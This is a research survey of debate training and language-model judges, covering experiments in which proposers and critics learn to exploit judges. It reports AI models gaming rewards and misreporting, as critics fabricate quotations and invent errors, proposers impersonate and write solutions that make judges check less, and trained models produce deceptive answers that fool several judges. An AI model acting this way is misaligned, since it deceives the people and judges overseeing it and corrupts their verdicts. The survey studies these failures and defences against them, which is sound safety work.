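During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the difference must have come from its input. The proposer had apparently learned to write solutions that made the judge check less.

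### Adding a critic with a word limit

When Kenton and colleagues added a critic and limited the length of its critiques, MCC stayed roughly stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and remained close to that level instead of falling. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 percent. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the key:

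$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

The gain at the peak is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak. This makes sense, because anyone training without an answer key would not know when to stop, and a proposer trained without a critic may be well past its peak before anyone notices.

Late in training, the proposer with a critic no longer used the impersonation and similar tricks that appeared without one, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the mathematics step by step.

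The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. This was still worthwhile because the critic was rewarded for each vote.

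In one published debate, the critic caught an error in the proposer's answer. The proposer had been asked for the smallest possible value of an expression. It found a lower bound on one of the quantities involved and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three positive ones. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

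Kenton and colleagues tested how long the players kept learning by matching proposers with slightly earlier and later critics, and critics with slightly earlier and later proposers. The win rate in ordinary self-play can't show this, because it stays flat if both players improve at the same pace. The critic improved for roughly the first 25 percent of training and the proposer for about the first 40 percent. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that the players were abandoning old tactics and later returning to them.

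### How certain the gain is

The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but has only one run trained on the answer key. Three of the debate runs had different word limits (50, 100 and 150 words), and the fourth had a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled them because their peaks and training curves were similar.

They calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats every sampled answer as independent. Answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If a model answers 100 problems ten times each, the 1,000 results contain much less information than answers to 1,000 different problems would.

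The 45 percent figure is even less certain, because it is one small difference divided by another. If debate accuracy were 73.69 percent, the lower end of its 95 percent interval, rather than 74.74 percent, the share of the gap recovered would be 23 percent. If debate accuracy stayed at 74.74 percent but accuracy with the answer key were 75.85 percent, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66 percent. The intervals are also calculated as if the answers were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

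Another difference between the runs could matter more for the claim about exploitation. In debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. The proposer therefore changed more slowly, and some of the apparent protection may just be delay. The three runs without a critic differed only in random seed, so they can't show how quickly exploitation would develop at the lower learning rate.

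Delay probably doesn't explain everything, because the proposer in debate reached a higher peak and, later in training, relied on different tactics from the proposer without a critic. Still, comparing the two proposers at equal learning rates, or after they had changed by equal amounts, would make the case for protection much stronger.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic almost always wins, *a* and *b* both approach zero, so the verdicts provide very little information about which solutions are right. That may be why accuracy collapsed here but kept rising in the Qwen experiment, where the critic perhaps won less often.

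Kenton and colleagues attribute the advantage of long critiques to the judge's bias towards long texts. They did not test this by padding critiques with empty text, so some of the advantage may have come from the number of objections a long critique can contain. A judge given ten objections may fail to detect that none of them is sound.

With a 150-word limit that excluded its private reasoning, the critic became more aggressive and used more bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

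The word limit also makes honest criticism harder. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and if it can't explain the error, the judge may accept a wrong answer. In these experiments the three limits gave similar peak accuracy, so there is no sign that 50 words were too few. However, errors in competition problems may be unusually easy to explain briefly, because a critic can often identify a single false step in a sentence or two. An error in a long research report might take several paragraphs to explain.

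Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their main result is therefore about a critic with a word limit and may not apply to critics in general.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its response. The weakened judge could rarely solve a problem on its own, so it depended more on the debaters.

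The critic took advantage of this. It fabricated quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and almost all of its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. MCC fell much more than it had with the standard judge.

Even so, the weakened judge did better with this critic than with no critic at all. It did better still when the proposer could reply to the critique:

| What the weakened judge reads | Judge correlation (MCC) and accuracy |
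|---|---|
| Solution only | Worst; the proposer exploits the judge very quickly |
| Solution and critique | Better, but the critic often bluffs successfully |
| Solution, critique and reply | Best; accuracy nearly matches the standard judge with a critique |

With the reply, MCC started lower than for the standard judge, which read a solution and critique, but it declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for lasting accuracy than the level. This fits the calculation above, in which a poor judge can still train the proposer as long as right answers keep a clear advantage.

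In its replies, the proposer also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The extra turn seems to have helped partly by letting the proposer answer false claims, and the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read all three turns. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference in preliminary runs because the verdicts were already reliable without it.

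The Qwen experiment also had a longer debate, but the critic spoke last in it. The number of turns alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a debate protects the judge.

### Instructions against rewards

The standard prompt instructed the critic to be an honest broker that confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. An alternative prompt instructed it to make the strongest possible case against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues found that both prompts led to the same adversarial, quibbling behaviour.

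We would expect this from the reward. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the judge will probably accept it and the critic will get almost no reward. If the critic raises a doubtful objection that wins one vote in eight, it gets 0.125. Every update therefore favours the objection, even though the critic is instructed to be honest.

The reward could also override a bad instruction. In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, and sometimes even mentioned it in its visible solution. After training, it solved the problems normally and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the ordinary prompt. This happened with and without a critic, but only the critic prevented later exploitation of the judge.

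The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call the test mild because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model learned in training.

Training did not correct the effects of every bad instruction. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so throughout training, because the judge kept believing it. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer improved about as much. This is a second case, from a different laboratory and with different models, in which answers improved even though the judging was worse.

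### Does it matter how the critic wins?

Only the proposer's first answer matters after training, so Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the pressure leads the proposer to write correct and well-explained solutions.

The Qwen researchers considered a similar argument, that dishonest critiques might be acceptable if the quality of the proposal is all that matters. But they thought the exploitation of the judge might well be their most important finding. Kenton and colleagues are also uneasy about this exploitation. Their critic looked for real mistakes, but it also made what they call "silly, surface level attempts" to convince the judge.

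Because the two players share weights, the model that developers eventually use has also practiced fabricating evidence. Kenton and colleagues worry that rewarding an AI agent for cheating at a coding task could teach it to cheat more widely, and the same concern seems to apply to a critic rewarded for inventing quotations. They list the effect of debate training on deception as a question for future work.

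Training separate models would prevent the proposer from picking up the critic's habits, but it would take twice as much memory. It would also stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning, which Kenton and colleagues mention as a possible drawback of sharing weights.

### Learning to persuade a judge of the truth

If rewarding rejection leads critics to bluff, one alternative is to reward them for getting the judge to the right verdict. This requires an answer key, but it shows what critics can learn. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and tried two versions.

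In the first, the model only had to say whether a solution was right, and it earned reward when it agreed with the answer key. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the second, it had to persuade the usual judge of the correct verdict by supporting right solutions and refuting wrong ones. Its reward rose slowly.

The model could therefore learn to recognise errors more easily than to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial assessment too rarely. They did not examine these transcripts in detail, so they can't say which explanation is right.

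A critic can correctly identify an answer as wrong and still fail to get it rejected, which is a problem for the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. This experiment also makes refutation harder than it needs to be by having the judge decide whether the final answer is correct. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so after the critic exposes the mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. If the judge only had to decide whether the argument was valid, it could stop at the first serious mistake.

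### Tricks that carry over to new problems

Kenton and colleagues also repeated some of the training with a fifth of the problems. With the answer key as the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on, but worse on new ones than a model trained on the full set. Some of what it learned helped only with particular problems. When the reward came from the judge instead, with no critic, the gap in reward between old and new problems was much smaller.

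They conclude that convincing or exploiting a judge generalises more easily than mathematics. A method for counting arrangements is useless on most geometry problems, whereas a confident tone or a fake endorsement can be added to any solution. If that is right, a few problems on which the judge can be fooled might be enough to teach a model a trick it then uses everywhere.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. A model that memorises an answer earns full reward when graded against an answer key, but may earn little extra from a judge that would probably have accepted a wrong answer anyway. This could produce some of the same pattern even if the tricks did not generalise especially well. Kenton and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they don't understand why the gap is smaller with a judge. A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of problem and count its tricks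 on another.

The finding helps explain why selecting the best of several answers is an imperfect substitute for training. Selection is done one problem at a time, whereas training can produce a single trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment gives this as one reason its own best-of-N experiments may miss exploitation that reinforcement learning would find.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

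Kenton and colleagues tried several simpler arrangements, and none worked as well as training both players:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem. The model exploited this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to present its solution in short steps, which should have been easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model spent effort on formatting.
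- **Draws or a fixed critic.** Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or used a critic that did not learn, did no better than training without a critic.

They take the last result as a sign that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion with best-of-N selection on coding problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic improved the proposer's answers on average, but selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference.

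The two results are compatible if a fixed critic works only for a while. Selecting the best of 10 or 20 answers is fairly weak optimization against the critic, whereas over thousands of updates a proposer can learn what the critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit a fixed one. Neither group has tested this by training proposers against fixed and learning critics for long enough under otherwise equal conditions. The DeepMind runs with fixed critics were also preliminary, and Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions.

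### Why the two studies sound so different

Carro and colleagues cite the Qwen experiment as a case of debaters learning to hack the judge and the DeepMind experiment as the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking. Both descriptions are fair, but the experiments differ in several ways that affect the result:

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH, mostly easy for the model | Harder competition problems with room to improve |
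| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens a turn | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer when there is a reply |
| Main sign of exploitation | Judge rejects more correct answers over time | MCC falls over time, compared with training without a critic |
| Repetition | One seed shown | Four pooled debate runs and three without a critic |

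Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first difference. If the proposer already solves most problems, a critic rewarded only for rejection will mostly attack correct solutions, so it gets much more practice at unfounded criticism than at finding errors. The DeepMind proposer made more mistakes, so its critic gained more from raising real objections.

The word limit may matter just as much. A 768-token turn gives a critic several times as much space as a 100-word turn, and the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge when it had no limit. The result with the weakened DeepMind judge also closely matches the Qwen result. In both cases, the judge could do little independent checking, the critic made things up, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues also found conditions that largely avoided this failure.

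The studies also make different comparisons. The Qwen researchers described how the judge changed during debate training, whereas Kenton and colleagues mainly asked whether the judge held up better than it would have without a critic. These comparisons can give different results. With the weakened judge, MCC fell during training, but it would have fallen further if the judge had read only the proposer's solution.

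It is harder to tell whether the proposers' improvement would have lasted as long. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, accuracy rose before it fell, so an early rise doesn't show that an improvement will last. The Qwen researchers based their cost estimate on a run of 100 steps, and their run may have ended before any decline began. Settling this would require training both kinds of critic, with and without a word limit, on the same problems for the same amount of time, and continuing well after the judge's verdicts start to deteriorate.

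## Rules and judging methods that limit exploitation

In the DeepMind experiments, a word limit kept the critic from overwhelming the judge. The Qwen researchers proposed two other rules, a penalty for baseless criticism and simultaneous closing statements, but had not tested them. Testing a rule properly takes a training run, and a badly chosen setting can spoil the run regardless of the rule. Arcadia Alignment therefore built a test that uses best-of-N selection instead of training.

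### Testing rules without training

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open-weight judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the solution was correct with a one-word output, "yes" or "no". The solution's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Once every branch of this tree has a score, the researchers can calculate how a player would choose under more or less selection, without sampling again. Suppose a pool holds *N* answers, ranked from 1 (lowest score) to *N* (highest). A player draws *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best. The chance of keeping the answer ranked *r* is

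$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, best-of-10 selection keeps the top answer 18 percent of the time and one of the top five 65 percent of the time.

In a made-up example, a judge scores four answers, three of which are right. It gives the wrong answer 0.9 and the right ones 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. After reading a critique of each answer, it gives the wrong one 0.3 and the right ones 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

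| Selection | Judge alone: average score | Judge alone: accuracy | With critiques: average score | With critiques: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.45 | 75% |
| Best of 2 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.51 | 94% |
| Best of 10 | 0.89 | 6% | 0.59 | over 99% |

Stronger selection raises the score in both cases, but it improves the answers only if the judge ranks right answers above wrong ones.

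The critic's choices are ranked by the same formula in reverse order, because a lower score is better for the critic. Arcadia Alignment works backwards from the end of the exchange, first selecting the rebuttals that raise the score most, then the critiques that lower it most given those rebuttals, and finally the solutions that score highest after both.

### What critiques and rebuttals changed

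On ten coding problems, selecting solutions using only the judge made the proposer win more often even though its solutions were correct less often, as in the example. But on ARC puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from small coloured grids, the same selection method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

In coding and formal proof (proving theorems in the Lean language), a critique lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. A rebuttal, which gave the proposer the last word, raised accuracy further in coding and on the puzzles. In formal proof, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so it mostly helped wrong proofs win.

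The debates also contained more text than a lone solution, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control that gave lone proposers a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better in coding and on the puzzles, but in formal proof the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

The most effective coding critiques gave a concrete counterexample. One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had fitted a formula to the single sample answer in the problem statement. A weak critique called the formula wrong despite reporting that it matched every small case worked out, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and gave the right answer as 4. This lowered the score to zero.

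The right answer is 5: one step to the first tip, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other tip. The critique was right that the formula is wrong, but its own figure is wrong too, and a one-word verdict can't show whether the judge noticed that second error. An invented counterexample to a correct formula might have worked just as well.

Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference on average. It helped on five of the ten coding problems, where the better critiques contained a working counterexample, and hurt on one where even the best critiques lacked one. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed because stronger selection leaves fewer critiques for each estimate. A follow-up comment under the post reports that most of the gain from extra critiques came from averaging a solution's score over many ordinary critiques, and that looking for the harshest critique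 added little.

The main experiments covered only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet usually got them wrong, though 30 randomly drawn questions gave similar trends. The debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic might list several false flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critic. The judge, which gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, is also cruder than a judge in real training. When the researchers let it reason on the coding problems, the proposer's accuracy rose in the condition without a critic, but little else changed.

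The largest gap is that no model learned anything, so the results can't show whether a proposer would eventually find ways around the critic.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues changed the critic's goal by telling it that it loses if it attacks a solution the judge accepts, and that both players can win if the solution is correct and the critic agrees. This removes the incentive to reject everything. In training, however, it could give both players an incentive to persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer, because both would win if the critic endorsed the answer and the judge accepted it. The experiment involved no training, so it did not test this.

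The researchers compared debate with open consultancy in five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right).$$

If 80 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 80 percent. Its F1 score is 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.44.

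The table shows the results of adding a critic. Where there are two figures, the first is for consultancy and the second for debate. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Correct verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
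| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3%, 8.3% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7%, 18.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | +14.0 | 16.0%, 8.7% | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Coding | +1.4 | 13.5%, 13.5% | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Coding | −0.2 | 13.3%, 14.9% | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 could be due to chance. Rejecting more answers can by itself raise a judge's macro-F1, but that doesn't explain the three gains, because the judges' overall error rates also fell by 7 to 11 points.

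In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in the successful pairings also checked the criticism, while the other judges mostly summarised what each side had said.

One checking judge assessed a program that builds a tree with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. The critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program accepted any total from *n* upwards. The judge worked out the bound itself and tried a case neither player had mentioned, three points with a requested total of 3. The smallest possible total for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

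The gpt-oss-20b judge evaluated a program that fails when its input is zero. The critic pointed this out but misstated what the program prints. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and accepted the solution with 99 percent confidence.

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both missing in two, so the experiment can't show what either contributes alone. Claude Opus labelled the judges' behaviour, and no person checked a sample of its labels. But the drop from 82 to 31 percent is too large for a few labelling errors to explain.

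Checking objections matters more where false ones can easily be made plausible. Critics wrongly attacked a correct answer in 1 to 2 percent of puzzle debates and 3 to 11 percent of coding debates. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because several worked examples quickly expose a false puzzle rule, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. A critic trained to win would therefore have more to exploit in coding. They suggest rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, but have not tried it.

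### Instructing the judge to check

The judges in this study had instructions to verify everything, including one to distrust the proposer's defence. When the researchers removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did 8 points better in consultancy and about the same in debate, which halved debate's lead to 7.3 points.

The instructions seem to have led this judge to invent errors. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them because it wrongly concluded that one line would corrupt the end of a list, which the line before it prevents. The same change had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, whose scores fell in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

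Using a stronger judge is a more dependable improvement. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 in debate stayed at about 0.84. Much of the critic's contribution had been to make up for ability the smaller judge lacked.

### Training a model against a better judge

These comparisons measure how well a judge labels answers that nobody has optimised to fool it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models, with no debate opponent, against judges that reason before scoring and judges that don't.

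Researchers from Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce its scores. On an ordinary test, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference only slightly more than the others did, but the difference was large when the judges were used to train other models. Models trained against judges without reasoning scored increasingly well with their own judge and increasingly badly with the reference judge. Models trained against reasoning judges scored highly with both.

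Reading the outputs showed that the models had learned to write deceptive answers that didn't do the task and gave invented grounds for a high score, although by the usual test the reasoning judges had prevented exploitation. These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. The models learned this despite a rule against such answers in the training judges' prompt, which the researchers had included after seeing them in a preliminary experiment.

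A judge that is harder to fool may therefore push a model towards tricks that work on many judges. An opponent could have pointed out that the answers avoided the task, though the experiment can't show whether that would have been enough to stop the tricks from working. But it does show that agreement between a training judge and a stronger outside judge is weak evidence that a model is honest.

### Several judges

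Suppose a debater finds a trick that works on only one judge on a panel of nine. If the reward is the share of votes, the trick can gain at most a ninth of the reward. A trick that works on all nine can gain nine times as much, so training would favour tricks that exploit weaknesses the judges share. A panel therefore helps less the more its members make the same mistakes.

If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

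$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of the 51 may have wrong labels, but the judges also had a common lean. About half of their shared mistakes came from calling something a contradiction when, according to the labels, it was not.

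Using more varied judges has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of several judges did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven task sets. Asking one judge eight times, as the DeepMind team did, reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

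Judges can also discuss a verdict before giving it. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model choose the better of two answers and a second model criticise that choice. The first model then kept or revised its verdict, for three rounds. The researchers counted how many verdicts stayed the same when they planted position, length and majority-opinion cues, and when they asked the judges to reason first.

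Discussion between judges made verdicts less stable. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, 82 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. After one round of discussion with a second copy of itself, that share fell to 72 percent, and two more rounds did not raise it again. The other pairings and cues showed the same pattern.

Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but their measure can't separate bias from noise. They encouraged the critic to disagree with the first judge, which could make verdicts change more often even without a planted cue. Repeating the discussion on unchanged prompts, as Lukassen and colleagues did for single judges, would show how much of the drop comes from noise. Both bias and noise make the verdict a worse reward for training.

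In one variant, a final judge reads several independent verdicts. This did about as well as using a single judge and sometimes reduced position bias. With GPT-4o-mini as the final judge and four models supplying verdicts, consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 79 to 85 percent on one benchmark, while consistency when answers were padded fell slightly.

The researchers also tried a critic that uses PINE, a technique that changes how the model processes the positions of its inputs so that their order cannot affect it. GPT-4o-mini kept 83 percent of its verdicts after three rounds with this critic, compared with 65 percent after three rounds with a copy of itself and 79 percent alone. Adding this critic to the further judge's pool had little effect, since the further judge did not favour its verdicts. PINE removes only position bias, which a debater can't exploit anyway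 if the experimenter randomises the order.

### Bias detectors

A separate model, called a detector, can check a judge's verdicts for bias without changing the judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained detectors to read a question, the candidate answers and the judge's choice, and to explain whether the choice looks biased. If the detector finds a bias, the judge reads the explanation and decides again. This can repeat several times.

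To make training examples, the researchers added four biases: length, position, a false claim about majority opinion, and emotional tone. They labeled a verdict biased if the judge had chosen correctly before the bias was added and wrongly afterward. A large reasoning model then wrote explanations, and the researchers kept 1,670 whose conclusion matched the label.

With an 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges rose by 37 points on the length test, 10 on majority opinion and 8 on tone. The length test was unusual because the right answer was a bare number, while the wrong one came with about a paragraph of working. A judge that chose the wrong answer may have failed to solve the problem rather than shown a bias toward padding.

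The same detector raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on two outside benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 5 to 11 points, so the method can work beyond its own tests, but it seems to require a detector that can reason well about the answers.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the detector's explanation. When GPT-4o received only the detector's yes-or-no label, its accuracy on the length test rose from 72 to 76 percent, compared with 91 percent when it also read the reasoning. Warning a judge about bias helped even less. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge went from 56 to 58 percent with a warning and to 94 percent with the detector.

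Yang and colleagues checked whether their detector had learned a shortcut, such as always siding with the shorter answer. They built test sets in which the longer answer or the majority opinion was always right. A detector trained on labels alone failed on most of these examples, while the one trained on explanations still performed well.

They did not test the detector against a model that adapts. In debate training, the judge and the detector would produce the verdict together, and the debaters would learn whatever wins. The debaters might exploit a bias outside the four that the detector covers, or write speeches that lead it to find no bias. The study with reasoning judges gives some reason to expect this, because a judge in that study also looked good on fixed examples but rewarded deception once a model trained against it.

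### What the measures cost

Elasky and colleagues report that when the answer already exists, having Opus 4.5 judge it cost $0.43 per task. Adding one critique from Opus 4.6 raised the cost to $0.76, and a full debate with rebuttals cost $1.55. With the larger Qwen pair, the costs were $0.016, $0.021 and $0.059. Since rebuttals did not improve the verdicts in this study, one critique was better value than a full debate for labelling answers. Rebuttals may still be worth the cost in training, where the DeepMind team found that they protected a weak judge.

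In a training run with a million verdicts, one critique per verdict would cost about $330,000 with the Opus models and $5,000 with the Qwen models.

| Measure | Extra cost | Did a study above train models against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit on the critic | No computing, but it can cut short an honest objection | Yes, in debate |
| One critique | Raises the cost of judging to 1.3 to 2.2 times | Yes, in debate |
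| Rebuttals | Two to four times the cost with one critique | Yes, in debate |
| Judge that reasons | About as much hardware as the model in training | Yes, without an opponent |
| Nine judges voting | Nine verdicts for about two independent votes | No |
| Three rounds of discussion between judges | Seven model calls in place of one | No |
| Bias detector | About $0.002 and 1.5 seconds per verdict | No |

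Arcadia Alignment's method cost about $500 a question for the debaters and $3 for the judge. This is a research cost that would not recur in training. Rebuttals account for 50,000 of the roughly 52,500 model calls, so testing critiques alone would cost about $25 a question.

Several of these measures also require known correct answers. Yang and colleagues used them to label biased verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on a labelled sample before relying on debate. Calibrating a judge also requires human verdicts or an answer key. Such data is easy to get for mathematics and code but may not exist for the questions that debate is meant to help with.

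## Why exploitation is harder to notice without an answer key

Nearly all the researchers who caught debaters exploiting a judge could check the judge's verdicts against an answer key. Elasky and colleagues chose coding problems and puzzles for that reason, and they hypothesize that their results would carry over to tasks no program can check. Without a key, an experimenter can still measure the reward, each player's win rate, the length of the speeches and how often judges agree. But they cannot calculate judge accuracy, MCC or the share of right answers that the judge rejects, because these require knowing the right answers.

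### The same reward from a good judge and a bad one

Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 answers. Both of these invented cases fit:

| | First case | Second case | Needs a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 700 | 700 | No |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |
| Critic's average reward | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| Right answers | 700 | 500 | Yes |
| Right answers accepted | 650 | 400 | Yes |
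| Right answers rejected | 50 (7%) | 100 (20%) | Yes |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 of 300 (17%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | Yes |
| Judge accuracy | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| Judge correlation (MCC) | 0.76 | 0.22 | Yes |

Two judges that each accept 70 percent of answers give the same rewards, even if the second accepts most of the wrong answers. The acceptance rate depends on three numbers that are unknown without an answer key: the share of answers that are right, the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Many combinations of these numbers produce a 70 percent acceptance rate.

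A rise in reward is just as ambiguous. If acceptances in the first case go from 700 to 750, the proposer may be solving more problems, or it may be solving the same number while the judge accepts 100 of the 300 wrong answers instead of 50.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a judge's scores can rank models without an answer key. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, then the model with more acceptances is better, even if the error rates are unknown. If these conditions held for successive versions of one debater, more reward would mean more right answers. But a debater that learns to exploit the judge changes the judge's error rates, so the assumption of equal error rates fails in the case the experimenter is worried about.

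Using a finer scoring scale doesn't help. Vossler and colleagues proved that with three or more score levels, the true ranking can be impossible to recover, even with unlimited data and a judge whose error rates stay constant.

Disagreement between judges reveals some errors even without an answer key. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 200 of 1,000 answers, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 100 or more errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to find every set of scores consistent with the judges' verdicts, including sets in which the judges make the same mistakes. However, two judges that agree on every answer could both be always right or always wrong, so a trick that fools both raises no alarm.

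### Nobody knows when to stop

In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked. An experimenter with no answer key would naturally keep the version with the highest reward, which comes from well after accuracy peaked.

Shrinking explanations from the judge, as in those runs, can be spotted without an answer key, but they may be an unreliable warning sign. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, its responses became shorter under every set of rules, including the three-turn debate in which accuracy held up best. Anyone who stopped training when the explanations shrank might therefore have stopped a run that was going well.

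Another option is to find the peak on mathematics and stop training at the same point on other tasks. This assumes that exploitation develops equally fast on all of them. The same experiments suggest that it doesn't, because the proposer exploited the weakened judge much sooner. If the judge is worse at assessing research proposals than at checking mathematics, the stopping point found on mathematics would probably be too late for research proposals.

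The stopping point matters less if debate keeps a model near its peak, but the evidence that it does so also comes from mathematics.

### Reviewers who share the bias

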